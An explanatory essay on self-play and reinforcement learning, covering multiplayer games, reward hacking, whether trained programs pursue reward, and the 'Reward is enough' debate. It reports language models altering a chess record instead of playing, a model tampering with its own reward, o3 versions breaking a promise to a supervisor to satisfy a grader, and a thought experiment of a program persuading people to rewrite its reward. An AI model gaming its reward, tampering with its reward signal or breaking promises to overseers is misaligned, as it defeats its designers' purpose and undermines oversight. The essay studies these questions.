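The researchers tested four programs in 200 games, each with one program and six people. The better version of Diplodocus scored 27 per cent on average and ranked first among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. A third program, trained as a best response to a fixed imitation of human players, averaged 23 per cent. The margins of error are about four percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than this program or the best people, but DORA's low score suggests that a program needs some information about how people play. *DipLLM* (2025)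 fine-tuned a language model for the same game.

Having more than two players does not always cause this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play has succeeded in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. They also explain that OpenAI Five did not face the problem in Dota 2 because the five players on each team share all their information, which makes the game equivalent to one between two players. Generals.io could provide another test. Straka and colleagues built a simulator for it that also supports team games and free-for-alls, but they have left training on these to future work.

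## When the reward departs from what the designers wanted

AlphaZero received +1 for winning, which was what its designers wanted. In most other tasks, the reward is only a substitute for the goal. A program may then earn a high reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The term refers only to the program's behavior, whether or not the program wants reward for its own sake.

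Go and chess are unusual because several conditions keep the reward and the goal together:

- The rules define the goal. Checkmate wins the game, and the designers want nothing from the game beyond a win.
- The program can make only legal moves, and the simulated board has no faults to exploit.
- No move can change how the computer records or calculates the result.
- An exact procedure decides who won, so there is no judge to mislead.
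- The rules set the task, so the program can't earn more by choosing a different one.

Even in Go, people can disagree about the goal, as they did over whether KataGo's losses from passing too early should count. OpenAI Five's designers moved further from a reward for winning alone by also rewarding the program for gaining gold and destroying towers. AlphaZero can only choose moves, but when researchers told language models in words to beat a chess engine, some altered the game's record instead of playing better.

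### Hide-and-seek in a simulated world

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes programs trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an arena with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The players can push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

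At each step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, but players receive no reward for the first 96, because the seekers can't move while the hiders prepare. If the hiders then stay out of sight for 100 steps and are visible for 44, each hider finishes with 56 points and each seeker with −56. A player who strays too far outside the arena, an 18-metre square, receives −10.

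The reward doesn't mention boxes or ramps, but the players learned to use both:

| Games played so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first |
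| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box and ramp before building |

The reward stayed the same, but the opponents kept changing what a team had to do to earn it. A ramp is useful to a seeker only once the hiders have built a shelter. The strategies also depended on the arena. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one player on each team, only two stages appeared, and the hiders carried boxes around as shields instead of building shelters.

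The researchers expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, but not riding on boxes, which they named box surfing. Box surfing works because a player can apply a force to itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and if it grips the box beneath it, the box moves too.

Packt Hub, a technology site, describes two other tricks that depended on the simulator. Hiders used flaws in how the simulator handled contact between objects to push ramps out of the arena, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle to launch themselves into the air. OpenAI remarks that learning programs often exploit an environment or its physics in ways nobody intended.

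We can tell whether the reward or the simulated world was at fault by asking whether the behaviour would still occur in a perfect simulator. Box surfing and launching from ramps would both disappear if players needed solid ground to push against. The reward was correct in both cases, since the seekers did find the hiders, but the world allowed moves that the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. The equivalent in chess would be a program discovering that its rook could pass through a pawn.

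Hiders also sometimes learned to take a box and run away from the arena without stopping. Better physics would not have prevented this, because a hider who runs far enough is hidden. The reward was incomplete, and the designers fixed it with the 10-point penalty, which isn't based on a potential and so can change which strategy is best, as they intended. Adding a solid outer wall to the environment would also have worked.

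A variant of the game is harder to classify. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food around the arena, gave every seeker +3 for each piece that any seeker collected, and gave the hiders the negative of that reward. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

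This protected the food, which was the hiders' stated goal, and didn't exploit a fault in the physics. The reward was wrong only if the designers actually wanted large forts. Changing the penalty for going near the outer walls didn't produce the forts either. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box, although this strategy took twice as much training.

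### Language models that set their own problems

Most problems in mathematics and programming have no opponent, so researchers have adapted self-play to language models by having a proposer write tasks and a solver attempt them. Often the same model plays both roles. The solver's reward resembles the outcome of a game because a computer can usually check whether an answer is correct.

The proposer's reward is harder to define. Its designers want tasks that teach the solver something, but to measure this directly they would have to train the solver on each task and then test it. A common substitute is difficulty. The solver attempts a task several times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer then receives

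1 − s if s is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise

A task that the solver gets right in one attempt out of ten has an s of 0.1 and a reward of 0.9. A task that it gets right half the time has a reward of 0.5. The reward is zero for tasks that it always or never solves, since the solver can't learn from comparing good and bad attempts when they all succeed or all fail.

The harder task earns nearly twice as much, but it isn't necessarily better for training. Ten attempts at it produce about one success to learn from, compared with about five for the other task.

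Luck reduces the proposer's preference for very hard tasks. If the solver has a probability p of succeeding at each of n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the proposer gets nothing. With eight attempts, the expected reward is 0.47 for p = 0.1, 0.65 for p = 0.25 and 0.50 for p = 0.5. It is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts, it would be highest for tasks that the solver gets right about one time in sixteen.

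A more serious problem is that s doesn't show why the solver fails. The solver may be close to learning a useful method, or it may be making slips in a long, tedious calculation. The task may also be badly posed. If a question has ten equally plausible answers and the computer accepts only one, a solver that guesses will be right one time in ten on average. When the measured share of correct answers is also one in ten, the proposer earns 0.9.

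As training goes on, badly posed questions become more rewarding for the proposer relative to useful tasks. Once the solver learns a useful method, it succeeds more often on tasks that require that method, so the proposer earns less for them. The solver can't get better at guessing, so a badly posed question goes on earning the same reward. For a similar reason, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) abandoned a difficulty reward in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, where one model writes small programs and a second learns to predict their output. The first model can make the output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes, which contain nothing to learn.

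### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the 1 − s reward to train language models without any tasks written by people. A single model proposes and solves tasks built from a short Python program, an input and an output. When solving, it has to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The computer finds the correct output by running the program.

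Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages, and gives the same output when run twice. The last check removes many badly posed tasks. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although all the training tasks were about code. The best earlier model of that size, trained on tasks that people had selected, averaged 48.6 per cent.

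The proposer's reward probably contributed little to this. In a test on a related model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver's role. The same model still wrote the tasks but was not rewarded for them. It scored 45.4 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent when both roles were trained. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving checked problems.

The researchers also tried to make tasks harder by requiring new programs to build on earlier ones. The model often wrote a program that called an earlier one and returned its result unchanged. This met the requirement but made the task no harder.

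#### Badly posed tasks

The check for consistent output matters a great deal. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the output of Python programs, with and without a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 per cent, even when the solver's reward depended on the program's actual output.

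Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as the order in which Python stored data. Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every program produces one definite whole number. Solvers rewarded for correct answers no longer collapsed without the filter, but they didn't clearly improve. This suggests that ambiguous tasks had caused the collapse in Python.

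The proposer in these experiments received a reward of 1 − s even when s was 0, so impossible tasks earned the most. Absolute Zero gives no reward for impossible tasks, so its version might work better than this one when there is no filter.

#### Awkward tasks

A filter can't remove tasks that are correct but pointless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues studied this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. They aimed to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related statement meant to be easier.

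The proposer's reward was based on 1 − s, but the easiest 30 per cent of its statements in each round received no reward. Over a long training run, its statements became convoluted. More than 80 per cent had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These statements gave the solver more material to train on, but it proved fewer of the theorems the researchers cared about.

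Bailey and colleagues therefore added a guide, a copy of the starting model that scores each statement for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved theorem. They multiplied the difficulty reward by this score. For example, a convoluted statement with an s of 1/8 and a guide score of 0.2 would earn 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. A clear statement with an s of 1/2 and a guide score of 0.9 would earn 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

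With the guide, the statements stayed about as short and simple as the original theorems. The researchers estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the theorems with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. This gain of 1.6 points is small, given that they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. When they also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved theorems, the method did no better than ordinary training without a proposer.

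The guide's standards came from the researchers, who read the proposer's statements during a long trial run, looked for flaws, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize those flaws.

### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces difficulty with a gradient-based estimate of how useful a task would be for training. A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly, so it shows which way training on a task would move those parameters.

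CompassPlay calculates one gradient, g, for a proposed task with a checked solution, and another, g_ref, for a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should learn. If training on the task takes a small step of size η, the loss on the reference problems falls by about

η⟨g, g_ref⟩

The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. This number can be large merely because g is large, so the proposer's reward compares only the directions:

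reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖g_ref‖)

The reward is 1 if both gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a network had only two parameters and g_ref were (1, 0). A task with the gradient (3, 4) would score 3 on the first measure and 0.6 on the second. A task with the gradient (1, 0.5) would score 1 on the first measure but 0.89 on the second, so CompassPlay would give it a higher reward. As before, tasks that the solver always or never gets right don't qualify.

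The first test used Absolute Zero's coding tasks and the same 7-billion-parameter coding model. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw.

| Training method | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

These are averages over three runs, except for the solver-only method, which has one run. The difficulty reward did not improve mathematics results over training the solver alone, which fits the small effect Zhao and colleagues found. CompassPlay did better on both kinds of test, but its mathematics results varied across the three runs by about as much as its lead in mathematics.

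CompassPlay also used more computing power, with 95 hours of graphics-processor time per run compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When each was given about 69 hours, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. Its reference problems and solutions also came from outside the system, an advantage that Absolute Zero was designed to do without.

In a second test, on Bailey and colleagues' theorems in Lean, the new reward also had a loophole. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference gradient was to propose the same theorem again. After 75 rounds, 96 per cent of the eligible proposals were near copies, many of which differed only in variable names.

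The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J measures how much wording the two statements share. An exact copy has a J of 1, so it earns nothing. A new statement with an alignment of 0.4 and a J of 0.3 earns 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. From round 60 on, near copies made up less than 0.5 per cent of proposals.

With this correction, the solver proved 2,031 theorems in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 with 40 per cent less computing time. The researchers ran each method only once, so the difference of 21 theorems could be due to chance. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty.

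### When the judge is also a model

In Absolute Zero and the Lean experiments, a program checks whether an answer is correct. Many questions can't be checked this way, so designers may instead use a model's judgement as the reward.

Pu and colleagues tested a simple version in which the solver answers each question 16 times, and each answer earns a reward equal to the share of the 16 that agree with it. If 12 answers agree, each of them earns 0.75. If all 16 are the same, each earns 1, even if they are wrong. Without the filter for ambiguous programs, the solver learned within about 200 training steps to repeat the same wrong answer to a question almost every time. Its average reward approached 1 while its accuracy approached 0.

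With the filter, the same reward produced an accuracy of 67 per cent. But when the researchers let through 5 per cent of the tasks the filter would have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44.

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a separate judge when training a detector to spot hallucinations, which are claims in a model's answer that the source documents contradict or don't support. A second model, the generator, writes false answers for the detector to practise on. The detector examines each answer ten times. The generator's reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that find the hallucination, or 0 if none do.

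The generator learned to earn a high reward by giving correct answers. The detector rightly found no errors in them, but the training process counted this as a missed hallucination. It also labelled the correct answers as false, so the detector would have learned from wrong labels.

To prevent this, Yang and colleagues gave a reward only if the response lacked the correct answer or contained names that appeared in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then began to refuse questions or reply with empty phrases, which passed the check because they didn't contain the correct answer. The researchers added a penalty of −1 for such replies.

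They tested these rules on 500 questions and checked ten answers by hand for each version. With both rules, nine of the ten answers were real hallucinations, and the average reward was 0.29. Without the first rule, none were, yet the average reward was 1.00. The published formula allows at most 0.9, because an answer must be caught at least once in ten attempts to earn anything. The hand check is small, but it supports the conclusion that the generator had stopped producing hallucinations.

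Once the rules were in place, training the generator helped the detector. Across 11 detection tests, the detector's score rose from 82.5 to 84.4 over two rounds. With a generator that didn't learn, the score rose to 83.3 in the first round and then fell to 73.6. The rule against correct answers relied on existing questions with known answers, so the system still needed correct answers from outside the two models.

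## Whether a trained player pursues reward

People often describe AlphaZero as trying to win, or as maximising its reward. Such descriptions can make any of four claims:

- Training selects for reward. It changes the program in ways that tend to lead to higher rewards.
- The program's behaviour tends to maximise reward, whatever goes on inside it.
- The program represents winning and plans for it. It chooses a move because it predicts that the move leads to a win.
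- The program values the reward signal itself. It would prefer a recorded +1 without a win to a win without the +1.

A program can win without planning, and even one that plans to win may have no goal concerning how the result is recorded. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that a program wins, that it plans to win, and that it pursues a particular recorded result.

### Testing the claims on AlphaZero

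Some training methods use reward more directly than AlphaZero's does. In a family of methods called policy gradients, the reward R that follows a move a in position s scales the change to the network's parameters:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, and the last factor is the direction that makes the move more probable. Suppose a simple program chooses between two moves with equal probability. With α = 0.1, a reward of +1 raises the probability of the chosen move to 52.5 per cent, and a reward of −1 lowers it to 47.5 per cent.

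AlphaZero's training has no such step, since the outcome z is only a label that the network learns to predict. Training still selects for reward indirectly, because accurate values help the search find winning moves, which the network then learns to copy.

AlphaZero tends to earn a high reward against other opponents, including Stockfish. In self-play the average reward can't rise, and Russell (2019) notes in *Human Compatible* that AlphaGo's win rate in training stays near 50 per cent however good it becomes. AlphaGo's behaviour in lost positions is a poor guide to its purpose. Russell adds that once its search finds that every move loses to perfect play, the program chooses more or less at random instead of setting a trap.

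The search plans for a win, but the quantity it maximises is not the number that the training process records. If a programmer reversed the sign of z in the training code after training had ended, the program would play its next match exactly as before, because that code is no longer running. If the programmer instead reversed the score that the search gives to finished games, the program would avoid giving checkmate on the next move, because every simulation of the checkmate would return −1. It would play the opening almost normally, because few simulations reach the end of the game from there and the network's values would still favour the usual positions.

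There is no sign that AlphaZero values the reward signal itself, and little in its design would allow it to. The network's input describes the board and the course of the current game but contains no rewards. In training, a win and a reward of +1 also always occur together, so the program never has to choose between them.

### Look-ahead in a network without search

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search, so the search can't show whether a network learns to plan by itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this question in Leela Chess Zero with the search switched off. Leela has a Lichess rating above 2,600 even when it just plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability. The network could play this well by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or by working out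 what will happen a few moves later.

Leela's network has 15 layers, and in each layer it keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the ones that Leela solved but a weaker network could not, about 22,500 in all. In one of these, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. The researchers wanted to know whether the network uses the square where the rook will land when it chooses the knight move.

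The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board. In layer 10, doing this to the square of the future move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 per cent. Doing it to the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

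In another experiment, Jenner and colleagues cut a single connection that carried information from the square of the future move back to the square of the immediate move. The network has about 1.5 million connections of this kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations where the future move would land. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when trained on a network with random parameters.

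These results show that the network looks ahead in some positions. The researchers chose hard puzzles that Leela had solved. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also followed only one line of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines. The network held some information about the seventh move, counting each player's turn as one move, though this seemed close to its limit. The effects varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz also found that the network considers alternatives. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one winning line, the network often switched to another.

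However, looking ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move each layer of the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In some puzzles, a middle layer chose the correct move but the final layer chose a different one. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 such puzzles and got similar results, so the network had apparently found the winning line and then discarded it. It usually replaced a forcing move, such as a check or a capture, with a quiet one.

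Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. When they altered the activations so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. In a separate set of puzzles, the same change let the network solve 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. The change may therefore encourage attacking moves in general, which tend to solve puzzles, as well as stopping the network from overriding solutions it has already found.

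In 97 per cent of the cases where Leela's policy rejected the right move, the network's value output rated the position after that move above the position after the move the policy chose. A network that chose the move it estimated most likely to win would have played the right move in those cases. Leela's policy had learned to imitate searches, and it probably carried over a habit that works in ordinary positions. When the researchers ran the kind of search that supplies Leela's training labels, it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so the training objective was not at fault.

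The network had also learned from the recorded searches of an earlier version of Leela, so it may have learned to look ahead by copying a program that does so, without receiving any reward for its own moves. Information about future moves in the activations is evidence of planning, but we can't infer from it whether the network has a lasting goal of winning, or what it would do if winning and getting reward required different moves.

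### Turner's argument

Many writers on AI have assumed that a sufficiently capable program trained on reward will come to want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this doesn't follow. Turner calls a program a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. The argument that training won't usually produce such a program has five main steps:

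- Reward works by changing the program. It makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and this doesn't automatically give the program the goal of obtaining more reward.
- Training mostly builds on calculations that the program already makes. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's early calculations are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those.
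- Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If the robot receives a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly pursue other things.
- Some learning methods provably find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume very thorough exploration. A real robot may never try pressing its own reward button.
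- A capable robot with other goals has a reason to leave the button alone. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

The last step assumes the most, because the robot must already have goals, understand its own training, and want to keep those goals. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this step. Turner also accepted that some programs could become reward optimizers, but expected reward to become at most a secondary motive. If a program already acts for the sake of reward, training can strengthen that tendency.

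In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the program doesn't use a model of its environment to predict the consequences of its actions. AlphaZero falls outside this limit because it searches using the rules of the game. The point about selection still applies to it. AlphaZero receives a +1 when it wins and at no other time, so training can't favour a program that values the number over one that plays for the win.

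### Whether search is an exception

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target of programs like AlphaZero. With enough simulations, the search would reach the end of every line and score it by the rules, so any errors in the network's estimates would disappear. On this view, the network's only role is to save time by storing what earlier searches found. Gwern pointed out that such programs readily give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, as one would expect if the result were their only target.

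Turner replied that AlphaZero mostly searches over learned estimates, which may track something that was only correlated with reward in the past. Turner would agree that reward was the program's target if most of its strength came from searching over actual results.

The evidence supports each side in part. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela recovered the solutions to chess puzzles where its network had rejected the right move, provided it searched for long enough. But even with ten million simulations per move, KataGo lost most of its games to the attacker that captured its circular groups. No computer can search chess or Go to the end from the starting position, so the program always depends on estimates that may be wrong.

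Gwern and Turner also use the word "reward" differently. Gwern counts a win under the rules as the reward, while Turner counts winning as one of the things that accompany reward. In an ordinary game, winning and reward in Turner's sense always occur together, so no move by AlphaZero could settle this part of the dispute.

The argument continued in a forum discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*. One contributor argued that AlphaZero optimises a mixture of predicted and actual reward, because its search plays many simulated games to the end. The original AlphaGo's search does this, but AlphaZero's does not.

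In the same discussion, Gwern argued that even a model-free method can produce a program that pursues reward. For example, a network might be trained to choose between two levers, the left of which gives a reward more often. A network that receives no input learns to choose the left lever, and keeps choosing it if someone swaps the levers after training. A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to detect the swap and change levers, even though its parameters stay fixed.

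For example, suppose the better lever pays out 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent, and the chance that someone has swapped them is 1 in 100. A failure on the lever that was better is four times as likely after a swap. Three failures in a row raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 64:99, and a fourth raises them to 256:99, so the network should change levers. It has learned to use reward as information and to act on it. AlphaZero's network couldn't learn this, because it never receives a record of its rewards.

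### A Go program that discovers the outside world

Russell describes what it might take for a Go program to seek the reward signal itself. In experiments in the 1950s, rats that could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever did so until they collapsed. Researchers call this wireheading, and use the same word for an AI system that takes control of its own reward signal. Russell explains that AlphaGo can't do this because its world consists of the 361 points of the board. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the code that decides who won.

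Russell then imagines a more intelligent program, AlphaGo++, which doesn't assume that the board is all there is. The board alone can't explain what carries out the program's decisions or where its opponent's moves come from. AlphaGo++ works out by experiment how its computer operates and infers that other beings must exist. It places stones in patterns to see whether these beings respond, develops a language, and persuades them to reprogram its reward so that it always receives +1.

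To pursue reward, the program needs a model of the world outside the board. AlphaZero's search uses fixed rules that training can't extend, and its network learns only to predict results and imitate the search. Neither task requires the network to model where the board comes from.

AlphaGo++ also needs actions that affect the outside world. A pattern of stones can carry a message only if someone sees it, and nobody watches the millions of training games as they are played. People watch AlphaZero's matches, but its parameters no longer change during them, so it can't learn from their reactions.

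Finally, something has to make the program use those actions to obtain reward. Russell assumes this in his example, describing AlphaGo++ as designed to maximise its reward signal. AlphaZero's search scores a finished game by the position on the board, so a pattern that impressed an observer would not improve the score. Turner's argument also applies here, since a program could understand the outside world and be able to act on it without valuing the reward signal.

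Russell and Turner disagree less about existing programs than the thought experiment suggests. Russell calls it an oversimplification to say that AlphaGo has the purpose of winning, and prefers to describe it as the product of an imperfect training process in which winning was the reward. To prevent wireheading in future systems, Russell proposes designing them to treat the reward signal as information about the true reward. A program that tampered with the signal would then only lose information about that reward.

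### Programs that know about graders

Language models meet more of Russell's conditions. They have usually been trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins, and many can act on computers. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner cites this prior knowledge as one reason to think reward optimizers are more likely than in 2022.

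Turner still expects them not to arise spontaneously from ordinary training, and argues that most observed reward hacking is something else. A model that copies the expected test results into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but may not value the reward itself. Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards tampering with its reward. The model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

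A player's behaviour during training often can't show whether it pursues reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that training could favour the behaviour of a model that pursues reward, one that follows a collection of learned habits, or one that has an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model seeking a high return on each action would typically behave in the same way as one seeking a high return on the whole task.

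Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate some of these possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

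In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The researchers compared an early and a late version from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
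| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents probably made both copies think more about honesty, since the early version broke its promise less often than usual whichever belief it held. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone. In coding tests, the late versions also sided with the grader more than the early ones on average, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

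This is good evidence that the late version took account of what it believed the grader wanted, but it doesn't show that the model valued approval for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that a model could seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself.

Nobody could run the same test on AlphaZero, because it has no beliefs about a grader to change. The nearest equivalent in Go is changing KataGo's komi input. But the komi also determines what counts as a win for the program's users, so following it doesn't mean satisfying a grader instead of them.

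## From winning at games to general intelligence

AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgame play from a reward that contained no information about any of them. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence in general could arise in the same way. David Silver was also the first author of the AlphaZero papers.

### The argument of "Reward is enough"

The argument concerns agents, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. It has four steps:

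- A reward can represent a wide variety of goals.
- In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn a high reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them, and mislead rivals about the hiding places.
- An agent that does earn a high reward there must therefore have these abilities, even if nobody rewarded them separately.
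- A powerful agent could learn to earn a high reward by trial and error.

The first three steps lead to the main hypothesis, that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward. The fourth is a separate conjecture about how to build an agent with those abilities. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent would learn in a reasonable time, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments.

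"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example. Earlier researchers had treated openings, local shapes, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together from a single objective. It also learned to balance territory against influence, which nobody had managed to define satisfactorily. When trained on chess with the same method, it learned the skills of that game.

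Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment and extrapolate from it to the natural world. They illustrate this with an imagined agent that receives a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, make tools, persuade people to help, and found a company. They conclude that many different rewards could lead to general intelligence.

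### What the environment contributes

A program that maximises AlphaZero's reward in noughts and crosses learns little more than how to make and block lines. It differs from AlphaZero largely because of the game it plays. Similarly, the hide-and-seek players developed fewer strategies in a simpler arena with smaller teams.

This is compatible with the hypothesis, which assumes a rich environment. But it means the environment explains much of what the article's title attributes to reward. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent's experiences shape which abilities it acquires, but that some form of intelligence would emerge regardless. They do not say how rich the environment must be, except by comparing it with the natural world.

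KataGo's difficulty in judging circular groups shows that a program can earn a high reward without learning everything its game might require. Silver and colleagues claim only that an agent will acquire the abilities it repeatedly needs in its environment, and the opponent in KataGo's environment seldom tested its ability to judge these groups.

Some evidence from Go suggests that different rewards produce similar skills. Leela Zero Score became a competent player by training on the winning margin, though it was weaker than a program that trained on wins.

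Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. The objection has some force, because for any behaviour one can invent a reward that the behaviour maximises. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this but say they are making a stronger claim, that intelligence would arise from many rewards that nobody chose for that purpose. An experiment could count against this claim if, for example, powerful learners in a rich world went on picking up pebbles by hand and never learned to communicate.

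The conjecture about trial and error faces the same practical difficulty that made a curriculum necessary in Generals.io. An agent that acts at random will find some pebbles but is very unlikely to start a company.

### Whether one number is enough

AlphaZero's reward is a single number, or scalar. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that this may suit a board game, but argues that most agents have several conflicting objectives. Animals need food, water and safety, and the importance of each changes with circumstances. Evolution may favour only reproduction, but it produced animals with many separate drives.

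Silver and colleagues had suggested combining objectives into a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can never favour some reasonable compromises. Suppose a self-driving taxi can drive in three ways:

| Driving style | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 |

If safety has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the cautious style scores 10w, the fast style scores 10(1 − w), and the moderate style always scores 4. For any w, one of the two extremes scores at least 5, so the taxi never drives moderately. A passenger who judges a ride by the worse of its two scores would prefer the moderate style.

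The designer could solve this problem by making the reward equal to the lower of the two scores. This reward is still a single number, so the example shows a limit of weighted sums, not of scalar rewards in general. A strict order of priorities, in which safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties, is harder to express as a single number.

Keeping the objectives separate also makes it easier to change priorities later. An agent that has learned about safety and speed separately can adapt quickly when its user wants a different balance between them, whereas one that has seen only their sum has to learn again. Leela Chess Zero's separate predictions for wins, draws and losses have a similar advantage.

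Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, and that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal objectives, as animals did under evolution. They consider it more practical to design those objectives directly. They are therefore arguing partly about good engineering, and they don't show that a scalar reward could never produce intelligence.

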